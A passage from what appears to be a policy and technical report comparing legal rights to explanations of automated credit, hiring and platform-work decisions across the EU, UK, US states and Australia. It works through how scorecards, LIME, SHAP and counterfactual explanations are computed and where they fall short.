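In the EU, a law specific to credit now goes further than the GDPR. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. It includes loans of under 200 euros and "buy now, pay later" schemes, which its 2008 predecessor largely left out. The GDPR still applies alongside it.

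Article 18 of the directive, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), contains the duty to explain. Paragraph 8 applies where the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then obtain human intervention from the lender, which means she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

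These rights apply even when a loan officer reads the file carefully. Łukasz Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, even after the SCHUFA ruling. An applicant whose score was one of several considerations may struggle to show under the GDPR that the lender "drew strongly" on it, whereas under the directive she only has to show that it was part of the assessment. Since lenders routinely look up applicants in electronic databases, few assessments are likely to fall outside the directive's rules.

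The directive also counts the explanation as a form of human intervention, whereas the GDPR treats the two separately. On a literal reading, an automatically generated letter would not be enough, and someone at the lender would have to provide the explanation or at least take responsibility for it. No court has yet decided this.

When a lender rejects an application, paragraph 9 requires it to tell the consumer without delay. Where applicable, the lender must also say that the assessment relied on automated processing, that the consumer has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. The consumer gets an explanation only if she requests it, so one who doesn't ask learns less than a US applicant whose lender gives the reasons in its first letter.

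Under paragraph 6, a lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay it as agreed. A sympathetic reviewer therefore cannot waive a poor result and must find a mistake or new information that changes the assessment. The reviewer can check whether the assessment followed the directive's restrictions on data. Lenders may not use health data, other sensitive categories of data, or social networks as an outside source, and they may not rely exclusively on credit history.

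Górski considers the content of the explanation "anything but clear". The word "logic" could mean anything from a bare statement that the lender used AI to the full formula. It could also mean the general weight of each factor or the factor that decided one case. These may differ, since a model might give income half the weight overall and still refuse a particular applicant because of her credit history. He argues that technical output of this kind seldom helps consumers, and that a lender should also offer a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the result. He compares this to what we expect of a judge, who need not describe the firing of his neurons but, when he follows an expert's opinion, must do more than report that the expert gave it.

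A justification for the decision would make the review more useful, because a reviewer can test an argument against the lending rules but has no standard for judging a list of weights. But a lender can write a convincing argument for a decision that its software reached on other grounds, so the justification is worth having only in addition to a faithful account of what caused the decision.

Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, according to A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm. They should have passed national laws to implement them a year earlier, but in May 2026 the firm reported that Ireland had still not published its legislation. In a country without such a law, a refused applicant cannot enforce Article 18 against a private bank and has to rely on the GDPR instead.

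The directive also excludes mortgages, which have their own directive. Member states may exempt certain cards whose balance the bank collects in full each month without interest. A contract for a continuing service that the customer pays for in instalments does not count as credit. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract worth 10 euros a month over her creditworthiness, would therefore probably get no explanation under Article 18.

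### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mostly a product safety law that sets duties for the firms that build and use AI systems. Article 86 is unusual because it gives a right to the people affected by decisions. The official text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system" and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the affected person considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

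The article does not contain the word "solely". A manager who reads a candidate ranking and then chooses whom to interview has taken a decision on the basis of the output, and rejected candidates can ask about both the ranking and the choice. It is less certain how much the output must have influenced the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, summarises the right in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. The article does not contain "mainly" either, and adding it would revive much of the argument over what the human contributed.

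High-risk systems are those listed in the act's Annex III. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the list covers most of the decisions discussed here. The list includes systems for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, allocating tasks by personal traits, and deciding on promotion or termination. It also includes systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. It does not include car insurance, and its entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank customer flagged by a fraud system may therefore have no claim under Article 86.

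The software must also be an "AI system", which the act defines as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The Berlin bank's software, which applied preset criteria and rules, might fall outside the definition. The GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated processing.

Paragraph 3 restricts the right further by applying Article 86 only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 does not apply if a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. The GDPR comes first for solely automated decisions, so Article 86 is mainly useful for decisions in which a human took part. Together the two laws come close to a general right to an explanation in the areas on the list, but the affected person may have to find out how much a human contributed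 before she knows which law to cite. BEUC wants official guidelines so that consumers do not get contradictory answers depending on which law they invoke.

For consumer loans, Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over Article 86. But he goes too far in treating Article 86 as inapplicable to all credit scoring, because it could still apply where the directive does not, for example if a telephone company's employee refuses a customer like CK after reading her score.

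The people who might use the right to an explanation in Article 86 largely agree on its purpose but expect different things of it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on the algorithmic society, has published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. BEUC calls it a cornerstone of accountability and argues that the CJEU's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* carries over, so an explanation must give people enough information to exercise their other rights. This is plausible, though the CJEU relied on the right to contest a decision, and Article 86 contains neither that right nor a right to human review. BEUC points instead to Article 85, under which anyone can complain to the authority that supervises AI products. An explanation would then have to reveal possible breaches of the act, such as ineffective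 human oversight, and few firms will volunteer that information to a rejected applicant.

BEUC also wants firms to send explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse a request. The first proposal goes beyond Article 86, which gives a right "to obtain" an explanation. Guidelines could encourage firms to volunteer explanations, but could hardly require them to.

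### When Article 86 takes effect

Most of the AI Act's rules, including those for high-risk systems, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards were behind schedule and many national authorities were not ready. The European Commission proposed a delay as part of the AI omnibus, a package of amendments separate from the one that would change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

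The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted text, entered into force on 27 July. For systems listed in Annex III, it postpones the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027. These sections classify high-risk systems and set the main duties of the firms that build and use them. The new regulation does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

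A rejected candidate will have no practical claim under Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials from when the delay was still a proposal, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so provisions such as Article 86 bind no one before then. The final law replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates but kept this structure, so the reasoning still holds.

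Some people may have to wait much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. A firm that installs a hiring tool in 2026 and leaves its design alone might never owe an explanation under Article 86. The preamble to the omnibus extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling the tool to new customers. Public authorities must comply by a final deadline in 2030, but private firms have no such deadline. Much will depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design, which the European Parliament and Council left undefined.

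### Platform work: decisions that only people may take

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that manage workers through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. It goes further than the other laws by reserving some decisions for people. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. A platform may use software to detect suspected fraud, for example, but a human must decide whether to deactivate the driver's account.

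When a person makes the final decision, it may no longer count as solely automated, and drivers could lose the GDPR's guarantee of an explanation. Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive prevents this by covering decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Workers can get an explanation, orally or in writing, and the platform must give them access to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the decision. For the most serious decisions, including suspending an account and refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

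The worker can also ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. These rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees, which matters because many drivers and couriers are formally self-employed.

Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the training and authority to override a result, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. It does not specify how carefully a person must consider a deactivation before it counts as a human decision, so an employee who confirms hundreds a day has formally made each decision. The written reasons offer some protection, since a driver who receives the same generic text as everyone else has evidence that nobody looked at her case.

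Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows such rules, since it lets the EU and its members adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

### Wide triggers outside Europe

Australia's disclosure duty covers many decisions but requires little of organisations. From 10 December 2026, amendments to its Privacy Act require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A bank must therefore disclose a program that refuses applicants outright, and also one that scores them before an officer decides whether to approve them.

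The policy must list the kinds of personal information that the programs use. It must also list separately the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and those they only assist with. The firm must disclose both kinds, so a human's involvement changes only the heading under which a decision appears. Individual applicants get no reasons, contact person or right to a review. In 2023 the government accepted a proposal to let people request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the amending act of 2024 left it out. Most businesses with a turnover of up to three million Australian dollars are exempt from the Privacy Act.

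Colorado's AI act of 2024, by contrast, promised individuals extensive rights. It covered systems that made a "consequential" decision, such as one on a job or a loan, or were a substantial factor in one. A firm would have had to tell the affected person the main reasons for the decision, how far the system contributed, and what data it used. That person could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses objected to the cost of the act's wider duties, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026.

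Colorado then replaced the act in May 2026, before its duties had begun. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences a consequential decision. It drops much of the earlier risk management programme but still requires firms to give the affected person a plain-language explanation after an adverse result, a chance to correct data, and a route to human review.

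### The UK and California keep the human test

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and removed the general prohibition on solely automated decisions. A firm may now make most of these decisions on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The stricter approach remains mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

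In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. The firm must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The right of access still covers the logic involved. UK courts may take account of the CJEU's 2025 ruling on what "the logic involved" means, but it does not bind them.

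The change reduces one incentive for token review. A UK lender once needed an officer's involvement to avoid both a prohibition and the safeguards, but now needs it only to avoid the safeguards. The safeguards still apply unless the human's involvement was meaningful. Article 22A requires firms to consider how far the decision relied on profiling when they judge this, and Article 22D lets a minister further define meaningful involvement by regulation.

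California has a more precise test. From 1 January 2027, firms must comply with its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A firm avoids the rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A firm whose reviewer approves every result without reading it is still covered, because the reviewer has not analysed the output.

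California's rules cover automated technology used in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Before using the technology, a firm must tell people what it is for and how it works. Afterwards, a person can ask how it processed her data to produce its output and how the firm used that output in the decision. She can often opt out, unless the firm lets her appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Firms can also avoid offering the opt-out in some hiring and work-allocation decisions if they meet other conditions. The rules cover less lending than they appear to, because California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, so a Californian who is refused credit by a bank will usually have to rely on the adverse action notice.

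### Whether the duty should depend on who decided

A right that applies only when no human took part is hard to use. An applicant cannot see whether an officer read her file, and a firm can hire a nominal reviewer for less than it would cost to explain thousands of decisions. Even a careful review leaves her uninformed if the officer cannot explain the score. BEUC asks for explanations of decisions that complex AI systems make "or support" for much the same reasons. US lenders have had to give reasons for half a century whether or not a human took part, which at least shows that firms can give short reasons on a large scale.

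On the other hand, software has some part in nearly every business decision. If looking up an address in a database triggered a full explanation, firms would send millions of letters that nobody needs, or legislators would weaken the duty until it required almost nothing. Australia's privacy-policy rule suggests that such weakening is a real risk. An officer who has considered an application can also answer questions about it and may already have heard the applicant's side, so a mandatory second review adds less than it would after a purely automated refusal. And if a firm owes the same duties with or without an officer, it loses a legal reason to employ one.

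That last argument is weaker than it looks, since the same incentive also rewards firms for employing reviewers who do nothing. The argument about second reviews is better, but it applies only to review, not to explanation. Someone whose case a person has already decided carefully may not need another review, but she still needs to know what the software contributed to notice if it used the wrong income. The case for removing the human-involvement test is therefore strong for explanations but only moderate for human review.

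A legislator who removed the test of human involvement would still need to limit the duty to explain. The law could require that the decision significantly affect the person, as most of these laws already do. It could also require that the software's output carried real weight in the decision, which is roughly the approach of Article 86 and Colorado. People will dispute what "real weight" means too, but a firm's records can show how often results change when scores do. They are much less likely to show whether an officer thought about the case before approving the result.

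| Law | Trigger | Content of the explanation | Right to human review | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | Any credit refusal, whoever decided | Specific principal reasons | No | Duty to give reasons since the 1970s |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing involved in the credit assessment | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Yes | 20 November 2026, through national law |
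| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output, if no other EU law gives the right | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No | Formally 2 August 2026; no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| EU: Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Decision that software takes or supports | Explanation; written reasons for serious decisions | Yes; only humans may suspend or terminate | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
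| Australia: Privacy Act amendments | Program makes a significant decision or contributes substantially and directly | General description in the privacy policy | No | 10 December 2026 |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | The decision and the technology's role in it | Yes, with limits | 1 January 2027 |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; logic on request | Yes | 5 February 2026 |
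| California: privacy agency rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Logic, output and its use in the decision | Sometimes, as an alternative to an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |

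## Formal analysis: how explanations are computed and what they cannot show

All of these laws assume that a firm can find out why its software refused an applicant. With no loan officer to ask, the firm has to compute the reasons, and the method it picks affects what the applicant learns.

A hypothetical loan refusal illustrates how the main methods work. A lender approves applicants who score at least 580. The applicants below differ only in income and payment record, to keep the arithmetic simple.

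| Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 620 | Approved |
| Low | None | 600 | Approved |
| Average | Some | 590 | Approved |
| Low | Some | 550 | Refused |

The refused applicant has a low income and some missed payments. The lender compares her with a reference applicant, who has an average income and has never missed a payment. She scored 70 points less than the reference applicant, and a list of reasons has to account for that gap.

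### Points on a scorecard

As a formula, a scorecard is a simple sum:

score = starting points + points for income + points for payment record + …

Lenders usually derive the points from past loans by logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the odds that a borrower will repay. They then convert the odds into a score:

score = A + B × ln(odds of repayment)

The lender picks the constants A and B to get a convenient scale. On many scales, 20 extra points double the odds. Suppose this lender uses such a scale and sets 580 at odds of 16 to 1. About 6 in 100 borrowers at the cut-off will fail to repay, compared with 15 in 100 at a score of 550 and fewer than 2 in 100 at 620.

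A purely additive scorecard could not produce the four scores in the table. Low income alone lowers the score by 20 points and missed payments alone lower it by 30, so together they should lower it by 50, from 620 to 570. The applicant's score is 550. Perhaps the lender found that people with low incomes who miss payments default unusually often, and added a 20-point deduction to the scorecard for the combination, which gives 620 − 20 − 30 − 20 = 550.

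Anyone can follow that sum, and it is how the lender reached the decision, so there is no separate explanation that could differ from it. Models of this kind are called interpretable. The lender must still decide how to present the last 20 points to the applicant, because they belong to income and missed payments jointly and a letter normally lists reasons one by one.

### LIME: a simple copy of the model near one applicant

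A complex model has no card to read. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, treats such a model as a sealed box. The firm makes up many altered versions of the applicant, runs each one through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Versions that resemble her closely count for more. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the result as a linear model g that approximates the real one in the applicant's neighbourhood:

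g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

LIME fits the weights w by minimizing the average squared difference between g and the real model. The remaining difference measures how unfaithful the explanation is.

The invented case has only four versions. Let x₁ be 1 if income is low and x₂ be 1 if there are missed payments. If all four versions count equally, the weights are −30 for income and −40 for missed payments. If versions with one change count half and the version with two changes counts a quarter, the weights become about −33 and −43. As the versions closest to her actual case count for relatively more, the weights approach −40 and −50. She would gain 40 points by correcting only her income, or 50 by correcting only the missed payments.

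The applicant and the model are the same, and only the definition of a close neighbour has changed, which is set by someone at the firm or by the software's defaults. With real models, there are also far too many possible versions of an applicant's data to test, so LIME draws a random sample, and two runs on the same applicant can produce different weights.

### SHAP: dividing the gap by averaging over orders

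SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and divides the 70 lost points among them. The firm starts with the reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the swaps, so the firm tries every order and averages the changes for each input.

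| Order of the swaps | Effect of low income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 620 to 600: −20 | 600 to 550: −50 |
| Missed payments first | 590 to 550: −40 | 620 to 590: −30 |
| Average (Shapley share) | −30 | −40 |

The shares add up to exactly −70. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

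In this case, each input's share equals its own line on the scorecard plus half of the joint line. The scorecard does not specify how to divide the joint line's 20 points between the two inputs, and SHAP splits them evenly. An even split is a reasonable convention, but it does not show which of the two facts made the combination so risky.

With 20 inputs, an exact calculation needs scores for more than a million combinations, so software often estimates each input's share instead. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul note that these estimates can be less faithful than exact values (*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, 2026).

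### Counterfactuals and changes a person can make

To find a counterfactual explanation, the firm looks for the altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real one, x, and reaches the cut-off:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 580

Correcting either fact is enough here. She would have scored 590 with an average income, or 600 with a clean payment record. Which change is smaller depends on how the firm measures distance, and no natural unit covers both a pay rise and a missed payment. Freiesleben and colleagues add that most software uses approximate search methods, which find a close alternative but not necessarily the closest.

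She could have been approved with an income below the average. Suppose she earns 20,000 euros a year, the average is 32,000, and her score rises evenly with income between the two. Reaching the average would add 40 points, but she needs only 30, so the lender could truthfully write that it would have approved her with an income of 29,000 euros.

She would understand that sentence, but she may not be able to act on it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that counterfactual software often treats inputs as independent when they actually affect one another. If she moves to a better-paid job, a lender that also scores length of employment may take away the points she gained from the higher income. Some researchers therefore want firms to search for the easiest set of actions, taking side effects into account, instead of the smallest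 change to the inputs. That requires a causal model of people's finances, which is harder to build than a model that only predicts repayment.

The applicant can't undo the missed payments and can only wait for them to disappear from her record. A lender can easily exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, but it knows much less about whether a particular applicant could raise their income by 9,000 euros a year. The advice can also go out of date, because it describes the model on the day of the refusal. If the lender raises its cut-off to 600 before she applies again, an income of 29,000 euros will no longer be enough.

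### One refusal, several true explanations

The Shapley shares above depend on the reference applicant. The lender could instead compare her with someone who has the same low income and no missed payments, or with someone who has an average income and the same missed payments.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Share of income | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income, no missed payments | 620 | −30 | −40 |
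| Same low income, no missed payments | 600 | 0 | −50 |
| Average income, same missed payments | 590 | −40 | 0 |

Every figure is correct, but income is no longer a reason in the second row, because the two people earn the same, and missed payments are no longer a reason in the third. A lender could defend the second row by arguing that it's fairest to compare people with others on similar pay, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that a higher income would have got her the loan. US lenders similarly choose whether to compare an applicant with people near the pass mark or with everyone who applied.

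Counterfactuals leave the firm just as much freedom to choose which explanation it gives. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In one of their examples, an employer's software rejects a man called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him accepted is one more year of experience, but the software would also have accepted him if he were white. If the firm reports only the smallest change, its explanation is true but omits what he most needs to know. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it isn't the smallest change.

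An explanation that helps someone reapply seldom helps her complain of discrimination. To reapply, she needs to know what she can change, but to complain, she needs to know whether the model used traits that she usually can't change and the firm mustn't use. Checking for these takes many counterfactuals. A model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general, so an investigator has to test combinations of traits as well as single ones. Two yes-or-no traits require three tests, one for each trait and one for both together, and ten traits require 1,023.

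The firm and the applicant may also want different things from the explanation. A lender that fears a complaint has reason to prefer the letter about income. Explanations can be made to mislead, and Machine Learning for Science (2022), a research blog, warned against letting them hide deception.

Huang and Grote would therefore let applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The refused applicant could ask what would have happened with a clean payment record, then with a different address. The limit is necessary because with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private data about other people, but it means applicants have to know which questions to ask.

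Huang and Grote's main example is Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. He had bipolar disorder and may not have realised that it affected his test results. Even if he had learned that a better score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his score reflected his illness and that the illness did not affect his work. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the law and the software could help people like him. This would put a human back into the process, but on the applicant's side and only after a refusal. They leave open how much of the cost of providing case workers society should accept.

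### What a share does not reveal

An applicant who reads that low income lowered her score by 30 points will probably conclude that an average income would raise it by 30. In the invented case, the increase would be 40. The mistake can be far more serious, as an example with three lenders shows. Their models differ, but all three give the reference applicant 620 and the refused applicant 550.

| Lender | Score with low income only | Score with missed payments only | Shapley shares | Single correction that wins approval |
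|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 590 | −30 and −40 | Either |
| B | 585 | 575 | −30 and −40 | Clearing the missed payments |
| C | 570 | 560 | −30 and −40 | Neither |

The applicant would receive the same shares from all three lenders, although a higher income would get her a loan only from lender A, the one from the earlier example. A more precise calculation would not help her, because these shares are already exact. SHAP averages the effect of income over cases with and without missed payments, so the result does not show the effect in her own case. An average income could even lower her score while income's share remains −30, in a model where missed payments alone give a score of 540 and low income alone gives 550.

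A lender can directly answer an applicant who asks whether a correction would change the decision by running the corrected application through the model. The shares an explanation assigns to each input are suited to dividing up a known gap, and a firm shouldn't present them as advice on what to change.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision by the same model, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations. In the invented case, SHAP with the original reference ranks missed payments first, while a counterfactual letter might mention only income. Anyone can see from a scorecard how both statements can be true, but with a large neural network, the firm usually has no independent record of the model's reasoning to check either statement against.

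Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose or use automatic tests of explanations, sorted the tests into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no agreed standard. They also warn against judging explanations by whether they look sensible. A strange explanation may mean that the method failed or that it accurately described a strange model, and a plausible explanation may hide a bad model. An auditor who only reads a sample of letters cannot tell these cases apart.

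### Whether the refusal was wrong

The applicant may care less about how the model reached 550 than about whether the refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. It can be wrong about the person, who would have repaid, or about the evidence, because the facts in her file, properly weighed, put her risk within the lender's limit.

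On the scale above, about 85 in 100 people with a score of 550 would repay, but the lender refuses all 100. For those 85, the refusal is wrong about the person even if the model estimates the risk perfectly. No one can identify them in advance, so an applicant usually has to argue about the evidence.

Many writers have hoped that explanations, combined with common sense, would help people identify wrong decisions. Suppose LIME indicates that a higher income would lower a loan applicant's score. This seems absurd to her, so she concludes that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct and LIME's approximation of the model is accurate enough, she can infer only that the model's risk estimates are wrong for some inputs close to hers. The error may affect people who earn slightly more than she does but not her own score. Almost every model has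 errors of this kind, so the lender has no reason to reverse its refusal.

They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for a short if-then rule under which the decision nearly always stays the same. They expect other methods to have the same limit. Intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a lender may have to treat two applicants differently even if they differ only in being 17 and 18.

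This result concerns errors of prediction, so it is consistent with Kenji's case, in which one counterfactual gave him strong grounds for complaint. He would be objecting to the use of his race, whether or not it helps to predict anything, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such moral objections aside. For errors of prediction, they recommend three other kinds of evidence.

Incorrect data is the simplest case. If the missed payments belong to someone with the same name, the applicant can prove it, and the lender can run her file again. Without them she scores 600, and a lender that trusts its model has to accept that result.

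Disagreement among equally good models is less familiar. A lender's model depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that the training software starts from. The lender could repeat the training 100 times with different choices and obtain 100 models of similar accuracy. If 35 of them would approve the applicant and 65 would refuse her, then

chance that a randomly drawn model misjudges her ≥ min(35%, 65%) = 35%

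The bound follows because one of the two groups must be wrong. It applies to the lender's way of building models and does not mean that this refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. If the refusal is correct, the 35 approving models are wrong. Still, the split shows how much her result depended on chance, which is a good reason for someone to review her case. Agreement among all 100 models would prove less, since they could all share the same mistake.

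The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues show that adding evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of it. In practice, the lender has no model for the new fact, and the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters.

They argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to all three kinds of evidence. The argument is convincing for the data in her file and for the chance to submit new facts, which resembles the right to express a view. It is much less convincing for alternative models, because a duty to explain the logic of a decision hardly covers software the lender never used.

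### Only interpretable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, wants firms to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and to stop explaining opaque ones afterwards. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes her description of the usual explanation as a separate model that should "replicate most of the behavior of a black box". Because the copy replicates only most of that behavior, it can differ from the original, and where it does, the applicant receives reasons for a decision that the lender's model did not make. With the half and quarter weights used earlier, LIME's copy gives the applicant about 552 points instead of 550. Two points make no difference here, but closer to the cut-off the copy might approve someone the model refused.

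Defenders of opaque models reply that these models predict better. If so, a lender that gives them up will be able to give applicants clear reasons but will turn down more people who would have repaid. The loss may often be small in lending, where Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. It could be larger where the software has to assess free text, such as job applications.

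Górski also objects that "interpretable" means interpretable to someone with training, and that banks use interpretability mainly to improve their models, not to inform customers. A more basic limitation is that an interpretable model solves only one of the problems described above. The lender with the scorecard can still choose the reference that removes income from the explanation, and the points will add up correctly even if the missed payments belong to someone else.

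An interpretable model makes it much easier to check a decision. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out in a white paper that an opaque score also limits the lender's ability to recognise and correct mistakes. If no one reviewed the case at first, the staff who handle objections depend entirely on that ability. Rudin's rule therefore makes sense as a default for credit, and a lender that wants to use an opaque model should have to show how many decisions the model improves.

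### Causes or justifications

Górski bases his demand for justifications on the distinction in philosophy of science between discovering an idea and justifying it. Scientists may arrive at an idea by accident or intuition, but they defend it with evidence, and the defence need not retrace the discovery. In his view, technical explanations describe only the discovery. He and his colleagues showed the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP to lawyers, who did not know how to interpret it.

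*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) argues that a person who asks why a bank rejected her credit card application wants reasons that justify the rejection, not just its causes. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a paper on the AI Act's right to explanation, argues that the law calls for both intelligible causes and a justification, and that most machine learning can provide neither.

The invented refusal shows what a justification could add. Missed payments lower the applicant's score by 50 points because her income is low, but would lower the score of someone with an average income by only 30. SHAP reports only a share of −40. A lender that has to justify the difference might say that people on low incomes have less money in reserve to catch up, and that its past loans confirm this. The applicant could then dispute whether this applies to her, since she may have substantial savings or a partner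 who shares the costs.

However, like the rule that turned away the applicant with the mistyped age, this justification would remain sound even if the recorded facts were wrong. For Huang and Grote, justification concerns the use of a model for everyone it covers. Experts test whether the model is reliable and fair, and the firm has to prove that it is, whereas someone contesting a decision about herself has to find the error on her own. A model that is right 95% of the time may well be justified, but that doesn't help someone in the other 5%.

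Górski suggests that language models, supported by fixed logical rules, could draft justifications from the case file. Justifications would then be easy to produce, so it matters a great deal whether the drafted reasons are the real reasons for the decision.

### The case against explaining at all

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations of automated decisions benefit the people affected. They asked why the law so often requires people in authority to give reasons, and identified four aims: to improve the decision, to enable people to defend themselves, to respect the humanity of both sides, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

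The first aim depends on how the decision-maker thinks. An official who knows that she will have to write down her reasons is likely to work more slowly and avoid choices that she could not defend. This does not happen with a scoring model, and software generates the explanation only after the model has produced its score. For self-defence, they consider the output of LIME or SHAP a clue for engineers, not what a lawyer would call an explanation. They also question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity. Only the fourth aim can still be met, which worries them because a fluent explanation can make people accept a decision that deserves no trust.

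Their point about the first aim is serious for firms that have removed their reviewers. The obvious reply is that the pressure moves to the people who design, buy and approve the system. A credit manager may reconsider using postcodes once thousands of letters have to list "postcode" as a reason, and the US Congress intended a similar effect when it required lenders to give reasons. The three authors accept that some such influence is possible but expect it to be weak. Neither side offers measurements, and formal analysis can't settle the matter.

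The argument about self-defence is less convincing. An applicant who learns that her file contains missed payments can dispute them, whether or not that information legally counts as an explanation. The CJEU evidently thought such simple information could be enough, since it suggested that a firm might tell a person how different data would have changed the result.

Huang and Grote also point to a drawback of the alternatives. Some critics would assess a system's effects on society as a whole, or have independent institutions certify it as they do medicines. These checks might reveal errors that no individual could detect, but they would not give a refused applicant any way to act on her own behalf. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no replacement to propose.

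### Rating the methods against the law

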